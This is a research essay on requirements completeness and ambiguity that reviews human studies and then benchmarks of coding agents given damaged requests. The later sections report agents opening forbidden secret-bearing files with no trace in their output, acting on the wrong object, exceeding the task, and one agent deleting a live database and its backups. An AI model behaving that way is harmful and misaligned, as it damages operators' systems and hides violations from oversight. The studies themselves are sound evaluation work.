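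A table with few requirements can pass easily. Jaffe and Leveson observe that as few as two requirements can cover every case. "Delete the accounts of inactive users and keep all others" does this without overlap, but leaves "inactive" unclear. A final rule that says "otherwise, keep the account" also guarantees Coverage, even if nobody has considered the cases it applies to. Overlaps are not always errors. Heitmeyer and colleagues accept that a customer may be content with either outcome, and requiring one of them would then restrict the developers for no reason.

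Developers can attach the same tests to code. *An experimental Study using ACSL and Frama-C* (2015) does this for a temperature-reading function in an avionics project, which can report success, a transient failure or a permanent failure. One condition states that at least one of the three results applies, and another rules out each pair of results applying together. According to the study, such conditions soon become hard to read as the number of results grows. The number of pairs rises from 3 with three results to 45 with ten.

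### Asking what could defeat a goal

Unlike tables, which start from the program's inputs, obstacle analysis starts from the operator's goals and looks for ways they could fail. Van Lamsweerde writes in *Risk-driven Engineering of Requirements for Dependable Systems* that requirements often go missing because people tend to imagine a system in ideal conditions. The remedy is to identify as many obstacles to each goal as possible, assess how likely and severe they are, and add requirements to address those that matter.

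An obstacle O to a goal G has to meet two conditions. With W for domain knowledge, as in the formula that links requirements to specifications, they are:

W, O ⊢ ¬G

W, O ⊬ false

The first line means that if the obstacle occurs, the goal fails. The second means that the obstacle is possible, given what we know about the world. Van Lamsweerde's main example is an ambulance service with the goal that an ambulance reaches the scene once the crew has its orders. The goal fails if the ambulance gets stuck in traffic, breaks down or gets lost. It gets lost only if the crew doesn't know the area and the satellite navigation isn't working. Analysts draw these causes as a tree and stop branching when they can judge each cause directly.

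One goal for the deletion service is that no active user loses an account. Its negation is that the job deletes an active user's account. Since the job relies on the login record, we can ask how an active user could go 90 days without a recorded login. Besides connecting through another program, customers might stay signed in on a phone for months and never need to log in again. An administrator might also restore an old copy of the database, which would revert everyone's login dates. This last obstacle is less likely than the others but would do far more damage, so the assessment has to consider both likelihood and severity.

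Van Lamsweerde lists several ways to respond to an obstacle, including avoiding it, making it or its consequences less likely, and limiting the damage. The operator could avoid the problem with phones and other programs by requiring that any use of the service count as activity. A warning email two weeks before deletion would make active users less likely to lose their accounts. Blocking accounts for 30 days before erasing them would limit the damage, even if nobody had foreseen the cause. Each new requirement can have its own obstacles. For example, the warning is useless if it goes to an address the customer no longer reads. The analysis ends when the remaining obstacles are unlikely enough or their consequences are tolerable.

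A set of obstacles is complete if ruling them all out guarantees the goal:

W, ¬O₁, …, ¬Oₙ ⊢ G

Completeness is relative here too, in this case to what the analysts know about the world. Van Lamsweerde and Letier (2000), in *Handling Obstacles in Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering*, show this with the assumption behind the reverse-thrust accident, that an aircraft's wheels turn whenever it is moving on the runway. Suppose engineers know that the wheels can turn only if they are out, they are not blocked, and the plane is not aquaplaning. The failure of any of these conditions is an obstacle. The three obstacles form a complete set only if the wheels of a moving plane always turn when all three conditions hold. If the engineers don't know whether that is true, a fourth obstacle may exist.

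Asking for the necessary conditions of a goal can also bring out facts that nobody had written down. Obstacle analysis is therefore better than a table of inputs for finding a false assumption in W, such as the belief that every customer appears in the login record. Van Lamsweerde describes a tool that partly automates the search. It looks for runs of the system that violate the goal and generalizes them into candidate obstacles. A person then chooses one and adds any new facts that come to mind. The cycle repeats until the set of obstacles is complete relative to the facts collected so far.

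Goals have to come from somewhere, however. Van Lamsweerde and Letier cite a definition under which a specification is complete if it meets all stated goals. If the operator has only stated the goals that abandoned accounts disappear and active users keep theirs, no obstacle to either will bring up the unpaid invoices. Somebody has to add the goal that the company can collect what customers owe. (Some requirements are unknown even to the operator at the start, and a later section deals with those.)

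### Acceptance criteria as examples

Once the operator has made these decisions, acceptance criteria can record them in a form that somebody can test. A common form is Given-When-Then, which Dan North and other advocates of behavior-driven development popularized in the 2000s. "Given" describes the starting situation, "When" the event, and "Then" the result that an observer should see. Two criteria for the deletion service could read:

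```
Given an account with its last login 91 days ago,
  no unpaid balance and no legal hold
When the nightly job runs
Then the account and its records no longer exist
```

```
Given an account with its last login 200 days ago,
  no unpaid balance and a legal hold
When the nightly job runs
Then the account and all its records still exist
```

The first criterion defines "delete" as erasing data, not hiding it. The second resolves the conflict in the table. Both are concrete enough for a developer to turn into automated tests that create the account, run the job and inspect the database.

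A program that erases every account without a legal hold would still pass both tests, even though it would remove customers who logged in yesterday. A third criterion, that an account with a login yesterday must be kept, would rule out that program but not one that erases accounts after 60 days without a login. None of the three criteria applies specifically to users with an unpaid balance, so that row of the table is still uncovered.

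More examples rule out more wrong programs, but no finite number rules out all of them. If n criteria specify the outcome for n starting situations, P still contains every program that gets those n right and does something unintended in another situation. Three yes-or-no conditions produce 8 combinations, and ten produce 1,024. Dates and amounts of money add many more.

General rules cover cases that nobody has listed. "The nightly job never erases an account under a legal hold" is an invariant, a property that must hold in every valid run of the program. A test can try the rule on only some accounts, but the rule still says what should happen to the rest. A full table of conditions does the same for each combination of its inputs. *Completeness and Consistency of Tabular Requirements* describes such tables in the engineering software Simulink. Tools can check them for gaps and contradictions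 before any implementation exists. Later, the same tables can serve as a test oracle, which is whatever decides if an observed behavior is correct. (How much examples, rules and other elements help a coding agent is a question for measurement, which comes later.)

### Who accepts the work?

The checks turn up open questions, and they help only if the right person answers them. IEEE 830 describes the requirements document as a basis for agreement between a customer and a supplier. The customer knows, or can decide, which programs are acceptable, and the supplier has to find out before building one. Jaffe and Leveson also assume that someone other than the designers determines what the program should do. They define a document as complete if it tells designers enough to distinguish the behavior that person wants from other behavior.

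Suppose instead that the builder fills in the uncovered row. A developer or a coding agent might reason that a user who has been away for a year will never pay, and add a rule to erase the account. The table now passes the Coverage test, so it no longer shows that a decision was missing or that the builder guessed at one. Nobody has asked the accountant, who still needs the customer's address to collect the debt.

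Acceptance criteria lose much of their value in the same way when the developer who writes the program also writes the criteria. A developer who takes "delete" to mean "hide" will write a program that hides accounts and a "Then" line that expects hidden accounts. The test passes because the same misreading went into both. If someone else wrote the criterion, the test would catch the error unless that person had also misread the word. Shared misreadings are less likely with separate authors, but they can still happen, as one did with the pump requirement.

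The coding agent can still draft much of each acceptance criterion. Finding the situations a criterion should cover, such as a blank login field, takes knowledge of the program, and an agent that has read the project may know it better than the operator does. The agent could write the "Given" and "When" lines and leave the "Then" line for the operator to fill in or confirm.

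## Did these checks prevent defects when people wrote the code?

Researchers have studied indirectly whether requirements checks prevent defects. Some traced known defects back to the requirements, some gave people the same sentences in better and worse wording, and others counted the faults that reviewers found. A more direct test would be to give comparable teams the same project, check the requirements for only half the teams, and count the defects in the finished programs.

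*Requirements Quality Research* (2023) finds that research in this area focuses on rules for good requirements and mostly fails to connect them to later stages of development. *Identifying relevant Factors of Requirements Quality* (2024), a case study at the telecoms company Ericsson, also calls the empirical evidence scarce. A smell detector's precision, for instance, doesn't measure how many defects the smells would have caused.

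### A very ambiguous document

A large data-processing project was cancelled in May 2009 after taking more than 40,000 hours against an estimate of 10,000. Independent testers had found over 100 blocking issues, and the contractor believed that ambiguous requirements had caused many of them. To test this explanation, de Bruijn and Dekkers first measured how ambiguous the requirements were (*Ambiguity in Natural Language Software Requirements*, 2010).

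The study sampled 102 of the document's 279 requirements. Three professionals from outside the project each wrote down an interpretation of each requirement, and their interpretations differed for 66. Two reviewers with a checklist of ambiguity types found at least one type in 82, most often vagueness. A program that parses Dutch sentences found more than one possible structure in 94.

De Bruijn and Dekkers then looked for the root cause of each of 40 blocking or urgent issues. They included five that looked like cases of ambiguity and picked the other 35 at random.

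| Root cause | Issues |
|---|---|
| Contractor acknowledged a faulty implementation | 27 |
| No requirement covered the issue | 5 |
| Testers had missed an existing feature | 3 |
| Nobody could reproduce the issue | 3 |
| Testers asked for a new feature | 1 |
| Ambiguous requirement | 1 |

The one ambiguous requirement was that batch programs should finish "within a reasonable time frame". The contractor spent about 550 hours, roughly 2% of the budget overrun, making them faster and still didn't know what speed the customer would accept.

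This result depends partly on a strict definition of a problem caused by ambiguity. De Bruijn and Dekkers blamed ambiguity only if the program satisfied one valid reading of the requirement, the testers rejected it because of another, the dispute wasn't about a design choice left to the contractor, and clearer wording would have prevented the dispute. They agree that a vague requirement about keyboard controls led to a misunderstanding, but they didn't count the resulting complaint because the customer had left the details open on purpose.

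The count also leaves out ambiguities that people resolved before testing. The contractor knew from the start that the document was unclear, so it spent 180 hours on workshops with the customer and wrote an elaborate design. The project's records don't show how much of the overrun came from ambiguity.

Missing requirements probably mattered more than the table suggests. When de Bruijn and Dekkers re-examined 13 of the 27 faulty implementations, they found that nine had no corresponding requirement. The contractor had accepted these as bugs because the complaints seemed reasonable. At least 15 of the 40 issues therefore concerned something that wasn't in the requirements document. Some of these were comments on design choices the customer had left open, so a completeness check might not have prevented all 15.

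De Bruijn and Dekkers also rewrote five ambiguous requirements using the rules in the handbook by Berry and colleagues. This took about half a day, without checking the new versions with the customer. At that rate, the whole document would have taken about 28 days. The three professionals found four of the five new versions unambiguous. The average length rose from 25 words to 46, and removing the ambiguity meant prescribing a specific solution where the customer had wanted to leave a choice.

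A single failed project is weak evidence, but data from 40 industrial projects support the same conclusion. The level of ambiguity in their requirements did not correlate with project success, and a root-cause analysis found that ambiguity did not lead to more defects during testing. However, with only 40 projects, a standard test cannot distinguish a correlation below roughly 0.3 from chance, so a modest effect could have been missed. Teams may also work harder to clarify a document they can see is bad, which would hide the harm. De Bruijn and Dekkers suspect that ambiguity does more damage in a document that everybody trusts.

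### Passive sentences

One experiment measured how a single smell, the passive voice, affects readers. Guides to requirements often advise against the passive voice because a sentence such as "All transaction details shall be obtained from the Statement Database" leaves out who or what obtains them. In *On The Impact of Passive Voice Requirements on Domain Modelling*, Femmer, Kučera and Vetrò (2014) gave 15 students seven requirements each, written in the passive for eight students and in the active for the other seven. Each student then drew a domain model, a diagram of the people and things a system deals with and the associations between them.

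Students with passive sentences missed an average of 7.88 associations, compared with 4.14 for the others (p = 0.02). They also missed more actors (1.00 compared with 0.43) and more objects (2.00 compared with 1.29), but neither difference was statistically significant. The students could usually work out the actor from context, so the harm that the guides warn about, not knowing who acts, rarely appeared. They failed to do so in a requirement about a car's turn signal, where the actor was the driver. But only the active version of that requirement mentioned the driver, so the difference may come from missing information rather than grammar.

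The groups were so small that a few confused students could change the averages. Three participants given passive sentences couldn't draw any associations, although they had identified the actors and objects quite well. A common correction for running three tests would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.017, just below the reported p-value. Nobody built a program from the diagrams, so the experiment can't show whether a missing association would have become a defect.

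*A Second Look at the Impact of Passive Voice Requirements on Domain Modeling* (2024) reanalyzes the data. One of its criticisms is that the original test considers the effect of passive voice on each kind of omission separately. A student who overlooks an object can't connect it to anything, so missing objects may explain some of the missing associations. *Replications, Revisions, and Reanalyses* (2024) reviews the three studies it identifies on this question, starting with the original experiment, and concludes that passive voice makes the models slightly less complete. This is weak support for interrupting an operator over a passive verb.

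### Reading with a procedure

Inspection experiments measure how many faults reviewers find before anyone builds the program. Porter, Votta and Basili (1995) compared three ways of reading a specification in *Comparing Detection Methods for Software Requirements Inspections*. All reviewers received a classification of faults that covered omissions (such as missing functions or interfaces) and ambiguous, inconsistent or incorrect statements. "Ad hoc" reviewers got no other help. Checklist reviewers also got a list of questions, such as "Are all interfaces clearly defined?" Scenario reviewers each followed a procedure for finding one class of fault, such as inconsistent data types, which divided the work among the team.

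In the experiment, 48 graduate students in teams of three inspected specifications for a water level monitor, with 42 known faults, and a car's cruise control, with 26. *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*, by Porter and Votta, repeated the experiment with 18 professional developers at Lucent Technologies. In both groups, reviewers who used scenarios found a larger share of the faults than the others, and reviewers who used a checklist did no better than those who used neither. Team meetings produced no net gain, because the new faults found there only made up for faults that individuals had found earlier and the team then failed to report.

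Porter and Votta's explanation is that a checklist gives every reviewer the same broad responsibility and no concrete strategy for answering its questions. A reviewer of the deletion service could answer the checklist question "Are all error cases covered?" with a quick "yes". A procedure would tell the reviewer to list every field the job reads and write down what happens to the account if that field is blank, which would lead the reviewer to the blank login date.

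The evidence for the advantage of scenarios has limits. Teams that used scenarios in the first round had to use them again in the second, because what they had learned might have affected how they used another method. Porter and Votta therefore can't tell whether these teams were more capable to begin with. The specifications were also much shorter than industrial ones and consisted mostly of formal tables, so the result may not carry over to a request in ordinary prose. The experiments ended with the inspection, so they don't show how many of the faults a developer would have noticed and fixed anyway.

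Giving reviewers a language model may not help them inspect requirements. *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering* (2026) reports evidence that language models made inspection worse.

### Missing requirements in spacecraft

The best evidence that omissions cause defects comes from studies that began with errors in real software. Lutz (1993), in *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*, examined 87 safety-related errors in the Voyager spacecraft's software and 122 in Galileo's, all found only during integration and system testing. Lutz traced each error from the fault in the program to the human error behind it, and then to a weakness in the development process.

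Apart from faults at the interfaces between components, the main human error was failing to recognize or understand a requirement. Missing requirements contributed to nearly half of the safety-related errors of this type. Safety-related interface faults came overwhelmingly from poor communication between teams, often between software developers and systems engineers, and rarely from poor communication within a team.

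A decade later, in *Resolving Requirements Discovery in Testing and Operations*, Lutz and Mikulski studied 326 reports of unexpected behavior from tests of the Mars Exploration Rovers and 189 of the most critical post-launch reports from seven other spacecraft. In 65 of the test reports and 25 of the flight reports, the staff had discovered a new requirement or found that they had misunderstood an existing one.

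| Discovery | Response | In testing | In flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or incomplete requirement | Change the software | 35 | 11 |
| Requirements that interact unexpectedly | Change the operating procedure | 3 | 7 |
| Misunderstood requirement | Clarify the documentation | 5 | 3 |
| Misunderstood requirement | Change nothing | 22 | 4 |

Missing requirements and unexpected interactions account for about 12% of all the test reports and 10% of the flight reports. Wording also contributed to misunderstandings. On one spacecraft, "deploying" an instrument cover meant closing it and "stowing" it meant opening it.

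Missing requirements were also the most frequent type of requirements defect in an ordinary product, according to an analysis by Lauesen and Vinter that Lutz and Mikulski cite. The analysis covered 200 defect reports from the months after the product's release, and about half of them involved requirements.

These studies show that omissions reach the finished program, but not that a completeness check would have stopped them. They include only the errors that got through, so we can't use them to work out how many an earlier review had caught. A missing requirement is also much easier to see after something has gone wrong. Four of the 11 software changes made in flight compensated for hardware that had failed or degraded, such as a damaged solar array. In another case, an unexpected outflow of debris temporarily blinded a spacecraft. An obstacle analysis might have identified such possibilities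 before launch, but the engineers would still have had to judge which ones needed a requirement.

### How developers repair a poor requirement

The leading explanation for the weak effects of ambiguity is that developers don't rely on the document alone. They also ask colleagues, use their knowledge of the domain, and notice when something looks odd. Even if a word list flagged nothing, a developer at the company with the deletion service might remember a customer on long leave, ask the accountant what "inactive" means, or wonder why the first run would delete a third of all accounts.

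The canceled project fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because De Bruijn and Dekkers had no comparison group that couldn't talk to the customer. They were surprised to find so few issues caused by ambiguity, partly because the testers worked from the original document and had no contact with the developers. The testers and developers usually read the document the same way, and conversation between them can't explain that. A shared professional background might explain it, as it did for two vague requirements whose technical terms all three outside professionals understood identically.

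Such repairs take time even when they prevent every defect. In *Requirements Quality vs Process and Stakeholders' Well-being* (2022), developers and other staff at a Nordic bank said that requirements they considered poor led to extra work and communication, and to negative emotions. A study that counts only defects will miss these effects.

Conversation also resolves ambiguities better than it uncovers omissions, because nothing in the request prompts a question about the unpaid invoices. Asking about an unclear phrase can sometimes reveal an omission, though. In interviews with customers, Ferrari found a connection between ambiguity and tacit knowledge, which is what customers know but don't pass on. Asking the accountant what "inactive" means might bring up failed payments and then the unpaid invoices. But this depends on the right people talking to each other, and in the Voyager and Galileo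 projects, the teams on either side of an interface often didn't.

### What an unattended agent can repair

An unattended agent lacks the most important of these repairs because nobody is available to answer its questions while it works. It can end its run with a question, but then the work stops until the operator returns. If it continues, it has to choose an interpretation itself. It also has no colleagues who might overhear the plan and object, and it wasn't at last month's meeting about customers on leave. A human project often lasts weeks or months, which gives people many chances to discover a misinterpretation, but an agent may finish the deletion job before anyone has looked at it.

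However, the agent may have more information about the code than a new developer would. If its harness gives it access, it can search the whole code base, the tests and the change history before it writes anything. In the deletion service, this search could reveal that an account has unpaid invoices, or that connecting through another program doesn't update a customer's login record. The sessions that Liu and colleagues examined suggest that projects often contain the requirements missing from a task specification.

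Reading the code can also make a wrong interpretation look certain. An agent that finds a status field with the value "inactive" may not consider login dates, and so build the program that deletes customers after a failed payment. A model's general knowledge may include the fact that companies often have to keep invoices, but not that this accountant still needs a debtor's address.

An agent can notice oddities too, for example by counting the affected accounts before deleting any, but what it does next matters more. A developer who sees that a third of the accounts would disappear will probably tell someone, while an agent may explain the number away, as some agents did with discrepancies in *Finding the Right Fit*. Even an agent that takes the number seriously may be unable to tell from the project whether the operator wants those accounts erased or blocked.

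## Do flawed requests make coding agents fail more often?

To test this, researchers take a working specification, damage it in a controlled way, and grade the resulting programs with the original tests. A language model can attempt the same task many times without remembering earlier attempts, so these experiments can avoid the small samples that weaken studies of human developers. The measured decline in performance ranges from too small to confirm to almost total. The experiments removed different kinds of information, and some left the missing information where the model could find it.

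### Smells that preserve the meaning

Villamizar and colleagues took 74 requirements for four games (Dice, Arkanoid, Snake and the card game Scopa) and wrote versions with smells. For example, one Dice requirement originally gave the number of points at which a player's color turns purple, but the version with a smell requires only that the points be "sufficient to win". GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 then wrote each game in Java five times at each of five smell densities. For Dice, these ranged from no smells to 17 in 25 requirements.

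Pass rates mostly fell when requests were flawed. DeepSeek-V3 fell from 88.0% to 77.6% on Dice and from 64.3% to 52.9% on Snake, and GPT-4o fell from 72.5% to 57.5% on Scopa. On Arkanoid, GPT-4o stayed above 88% and DeepSeek-V3 above 90% throughout. No category of smell was consistently more harmful than the others, and none of the results were statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

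The test for a trend could hardly have reached significance. Five pass rates can be ordered in 120 ways, so even a rate that drops at every step has a p-value of 2 in 120, or about 0.017, which is above the corrected threshold of 0.0033. DeepSeek-V3's average dropped at every step on two of the four games, so the experiment is compatible with a real effect of several percentage points.

Several features of this study also make a small effect more likely. Villamizar and colleagues wrote each smell to preserve the requirement's intent, and they gave the models a program skeleton with classes and methods already named. The games are common programming exercises that may have appeared in the models' training data. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at interpreting vague phrases.

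### Short functions with no other clues

*When Prompts Go Wrong* (Larbi, Bouyousfi and colleagues, 2025), an early experiment, found much larger effects. It used two benchmarks of short Python functions, HumanEval (164 tasks) and MBPP (974 tasks). GPT-4 rewrote the task descriptions to make them incomplete, ambiguous or contradictory, and five reviewers checked the new versions. The table shows the percentage of tasks that two of the seven models each solved at the first attempt.

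| Model and benchmark | Original | Incomplete | Ambiguous | Contradictory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, HumanEval | 73.8 | 45.1 | 34.8 | 6.7 |
| GPT-4, MBPP | 38.6 | 10.4 | 15.6 | 8.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, HumanEval | 86.0 | 61.1 | 56.1 | 8.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, MBPP | 50.3 | 31.2 | 32.8 | 14.7 |

One task is to compute the volume of a triangular prism. Without the word "triangular", the model wrote a function that takes the area of the base as an input, which doesn't match the tests. In the ambiguous version, the prism is "a three-sided form stretched across a distance", and the model computed only the area of a triangle. The contradictory version mixes a request for code with a request for a formula in words, so the model returned both and failed. Low scores on contradictory descriptions are expected, since a program can pass the original tests only by ignoring part of the description.

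Most of the faulty code ran without errors. On HumanEval, 98% of GPT-4's programs ran under both the original and the incomplete descriptions, but the share that ran and gave wrong results rose from 24.4% to 53.7%. An operator who only checks that the program starts would miss this increase.

### When the specification repeats itself

*When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (Akli, Cordy and colleagues, 2026) later tested whether that experiment had exaggerated the problem. Four researchers worked on both studies. The later study gave ten models the tasks from HumanEval and 1,055 from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming contest problems. A HumanEval task consists of a function's name and inputs with a short description. A contest problem has a longer description, constraints, input and output rules, and several worked examples. The table shows the average change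 in the share of tasks solved, in percentage points.

| Change to the description | HumanEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one constraint | −11.8 | −0.9 |
| Use vaguer words and names | −7.1 | −0.2 |
| Add typos and formatting errors | −1.5 | −0.4 |

Akli and colleagues attribute the difference to repeated information. One contest problem asks for the smallest possible sum of n "distinct positive integers", no two of which add up to k. They deleted "distinct positive", but an example still gave the answer for n = 5 and k = 4 as 18. If negative numbers were allowed, there would be no smallest sum, and if numbers could repeat, five ones would give a sum of 5. A careful reader can therefore recover both missing words from the example.

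Part of the difference arises simply because the models had fewer correct answers to lose on the LiveCodeBench contest problems. On average, they solved 24% of those problems and 73% of the HumanEval tasks. But even as a share of correct answers, the loss from removing a constraint was clearly larger on HumanEval (about 16%) than on LiveCodeBench (about 4%). For GPT-5-mini, one of the two strongest models, the losses were much closer, at 10% and 8%, so repetition may protect strong models less than the averages suggest.

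The small net change on LiveCodeBench also combines many losses and gains. Removing a constraint broke an average of 38.7 solutions per model and repaired 29.4. In one repaired case, the original problem gave an upper limit for the length of a road, next to a warning about large numbers. The model used a formula that works only for certain road networks, then switched to a correct one when the limit was removed. Akli and colleagues think that such details can trigger a memorized but unsuitable solution. Some of the repairs may also be chance, because almost any change to a prompt can affect whether a model solves a problem at the edge of its ability.

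All these models had to write their program in one attempt, whereas coding agents can look for missing information and fill some gaps. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) deleted one or two pieces of information from software issues in SWE-Bench Pro and let agents try each version three times. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 96% of the tasks at least once with the complete description and 79% after the deletions. GPT-5.2 fell from 88% to 69%. The size of these falls means little, because Pu and colleagues chose the versions by how agents had done in trial runs: 31 where the agent always failed, 34 with mixed results and 35 where it reliably succeeded anyway. The last group shows that agents can sometimes succeed without information that looked important.

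### Gaps in goals, context and constraints

*AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison. It covers 48 tasks adapted from two existing benchmarks, each in one complete version and six damaged ones. The tasks include repairing a Python installation, setting permissions on a directory, and office work such as scheduling a meeting. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, ran each version three times in each of four harnesses, for a total of 20,160 runs.

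The damaged versions make one of three kinds of information either ambiguous or missing:

- The goal is the result the operator wants. A complete request asks the agent to count the lines in a file. The ambiguous version asks for "a suitable summary" of the file, and the version with a missing goal names the file without saying what to do with it.
- The context is what the agent needs to know to produce the result. For a sales report, the complete request says which data source is authoritative. The ambiguous version refers to the available sources, and the last version also leaves out how to submit the report.
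- The constraints say what the agent must not do. For a meeting schedule, the complete request forbids the agent to open protected profiles and validation files. The ambiguous version forbids only material that is clearly secret, and the last version drops the ban.

Huang and colleagues scored each run separately for completion and compliance. A run counts as complete if it produced the required result and took the required steps. It counts as compliant if the agent broke none of the constraints in the full request, including those the damaged version left out. A run must be both complete and compliant to count as a success. The table gives percentages of the 2,880 runs for each version, and its last two columns cover questions to the operator.

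| Request | Complete | Compliant | Success | Agent asked | Estimated success with answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing damaged | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 | – | – |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.9 | 94.3 | 25.0 | 13.2 | 31.6 |
| Missing goal | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 | 31.8 | 36.6 |
| Ambiguous context | 30.4 | 91.7 | 27.8 | 11.7 | 34.4 |
| Missing context | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 | 15.6 | 29.1 |
| Ambiguous constraints | 72.3 | 46.6 | 33.7 | 5.8 | 36.8 |
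| Missing constraints | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 | 4.9 | 3.2 |

When the goal was missing, the work mostly stopped. Gaps in the context had a similar but weaker effect and required the most effort. With ambiguous context, agents used 69% more tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) than with the complete request, probably because they had to find and compare possible sources.

When the request left out constraints, the agents finished as many tasks as with the complete request, but every finished run violated at least one constraint. In a task to create a cloud storage area, 49 of 60 runs created it but violated a constraint, and none did so without a violation.

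Models that did well with complete requests didn't always do well with damaged ones. The two GPT models had the highest success rates on complete requests but the lowest average success rates across the six damaged versions. DeepSeek V4 Pro came last on complete requests and first when the goal was missing.

### What the zero means

Two features of the experiment make the result for missing constraints look worse than it would be in ordinary use. First, the agents could not have known the rules Huang and colleagues used to grade them. In the meeting task, for example, nothing in the damaged request suggests that the validation file is off limits.

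The damaged request also encourages the violation by telling the agent to "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful." In the complete version, the description of the tool for opening the validation file warns that it exposes protected credentials and isn't needed. The damaged version describes the same tool as a way to "get the complete validation packet for this task." An agent that follows these hints is doing what the operator appears to want. The figure of zero therefore doesn't measure how often agents violate an unstated limit without such encouragement.

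The scores for goals and context also need careful interpretation. If a request names a file but no task, the agent is right to stop, but the run still counts as incomplete. An agent can also fail by skipping a required step. In one run on a website's access log, GPT-5.6 Sol's report passed the content checks, but the run counted as incomplete because the agent hadn't listed the available tools first and had opened a preview it wasn't supposed to use.

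### Questions that nobody answered

When an agent asked a question during these runs, it got no reply. Huang and colleagues instead estimated what an answer could have achieved. For each run in which the agent had asked for information or permission, they replaced the outcome with the average outcome of the same model and harness on the complete version of the task. All other runs kept their results:

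estimated success = (1 − C) × J + C × F

C is 1 if the agent asked and 0 otherwise, J is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 otherwise, and F is the success rate on the complete version.

Letting agents ask questions raises success from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal is missing, because agents asked in 31.8% of the runs and usually did well on the same tasks when they had the full request. When constraints are missing, it adds only 3.2 points. The gain per question was almost as large, but agents asked in just 4.9% of the runs. Huang and colleagues calculate that agents asked questions in 37% of the cases where full information could have repaired a failure when the goal was missing, and in 4% when the constraints were missing.

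The estimate assumes that the operator's answer restores all the missing information and that the agent then performs as if it had known it from the start. It also doesn't count any violation the agent committed before asking, so a real conversation would probably achieve less. The low rate of questions about constraints doesn't depend on these assumptions. A plausible explanation is that an agent can finish the task without knowing a constraint, but can't continue without a goal.

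How often agents asked questions also depended heavily on the harness. With the same models, agents in NullClaw asked in 26.6% of the runs with damaged requests, compared with 8.5 to 10.7% in the other three harnesses.

### Acting on the wrong object

An agent with access to running systems can do damage that later corrections can't undo. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident at the company PocketOS, where an agent was reportedly working on a test environment. The instruction didn't confine it to that environment, and the agent deleted the live database and its backups.

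Their benchmark, UnderSpecBench, has 69 routine software operations tasks, such as deleting old branches, rolling back a release or silencing an alert. For each task, Ji and colleagues varied how clearly the request states the action (four levels), how precisely it identifies the object (four levels), and whether a mistake would stay contained or affect a shared system. This gives 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 requests per task and 2,208 in total. The environment and the one correct action stayed the same, and a program compared the system before and after each run to see what the agent had changed.

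When agents acted, they changed the wrong object or did more than the task required in 55.8 to 67.8% of runs, depending on the model and harness. The range is 27.0 to 46.3% of all runs, including those in which the agent did nothing. The next table covers only the runs in which an agent acted, and a run can count as both "wrong object" and "too much".

| Request | Correct and nothing more (%) | Wrong object (%) | Too much (%) |
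|---|---|---|---|
| Object named exactly | 67.9 | 9.6 | 31.4 |
| Object least clear | 8.6 | 75.1 | 87.0 |
| Action stated fully | 50.9 | 31.9 | 47.3 |
| Action least clear | 29.4 | 50.4 | 66.3 |
| Contained system | 42.4 | 37.3 | 54.9 |
| Shared or live system | 43.0 | 37.6 | 54.3 |

Requests that did not clearly identify the object caused by far the most harm. When a request referred to "the old one" and several objects fit the description, agents usually picked a plausible candidate and went ahead. Even when the request gave the exact name, agents went further than necessary in nearly a third of those runs. Agents were also no more careful when a mistake would spread, acting in 65.5% of runs on contained systems and 64.0% on shared ones.

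How often agents asked for clarification depended mainly on the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in 44.5% of its runs in the Claude Code harness, while DeepSeek V4 asked in only 1.7% of its runs in the OpenCode harness. Agents asked more often when the object of the request was unclear, but hardly more often when the stakes were higher. Ji and colleagues suggest that an unclear object leads to an obvious question (which of these branches do you mean?), while danger alone doesn't point to a particular missing fact.

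These rates don't predict how often accidents happen in practice. The agents ran without a person to approve each command, and the tasks used simplified copies of real systems. A colleague might know which branch is "the old one", but the agents had no such knowledge. Four of the five combinations used small models (Claude Haiku 4.5 or Codex-5.1-mini), and larger ones may behave differently.

### Does missing content matter more than poor wording?

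Several results suggest that missing information hurts coding agents more than unclear wording does. The smells that preserved the meaning had no confirmed effect. Akli and colleagues found that removing a constraint hurt performance more than making the wording vaguer on both of their benchmarks. In the runs by Huang and colleagues, missing information lowered success more than ambiguous information did, whether it concerned goals, context or constraints.

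Other results contradict it. Ambiguous descriptions did more harm than incomplete ones for all seven models that Larbi and colleagues tested on HumanEval. Pu and colleagues observed that replacing a detail with a vague phrase such as "the file" can be worse than deleting it, because the agent confidently assumes a meaning, whereas an obvious gap might have prompted it to ask. The worst results of Ji and colleagues also came from a problem of wording, since the phrase "the old one" mentions an object but doesn't say which.

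The experiments also have no common scale for the two faults. There is no known way to equate some number of vague adjectives with one missing constraint, so a researcher can make either fault look worse by choosing more severe examples of it.

In all of these results, a flaw in the request does harm when the agent has no other information that clarifies what was meant. For example, "Delete the old branch" is safe if the project has one old branch but dangerous if it has four. A smell detector can't tell these projects apart because the request reads the same in both.

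### Is an unstated constraint the most dangerous gap?

An operator who reads only an agent's finished work may not be able to tell that the agent broke the rules. In the access-log task, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote twelve reports across two harnesses, six from the complete request and six from the one with ambiguous constraints. All twelve files were byte-for-byte identical, but in five of the runs the agent had broken the rules about what it may access, in some cases by opening a file that contained secrets.

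Agents finished the work but broke a rule in 77.5% of runs with missing constraints and 38.6% of runs with ambiguous ones. When the goal or context was damaged instead, the share was always below 3%. The 38.6% figure is the fairer one because those requests still contained a warning about secret material. But their tool descriptions also presented the forbidden files as part of the task, so even that figure comes from a test designed to tempt the agent.

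Other gaps can also produce work that looks finished. Huang and colleagues looked more closely at one combination, GLM-5.3 in the Codex harness. When the goal was ambiguous, well over half of its runs failed to complete the task, but only about a quarter lacked a final action such as submitting a result. Many of the failed runs must therefore have delivered something other than what the operator wanted. An agent that deletes the wrong branch may likewise report success. The operator may notice these errors by looking at the result, whereas a broken access rule may leave no trace outside the log of the agent's actions.

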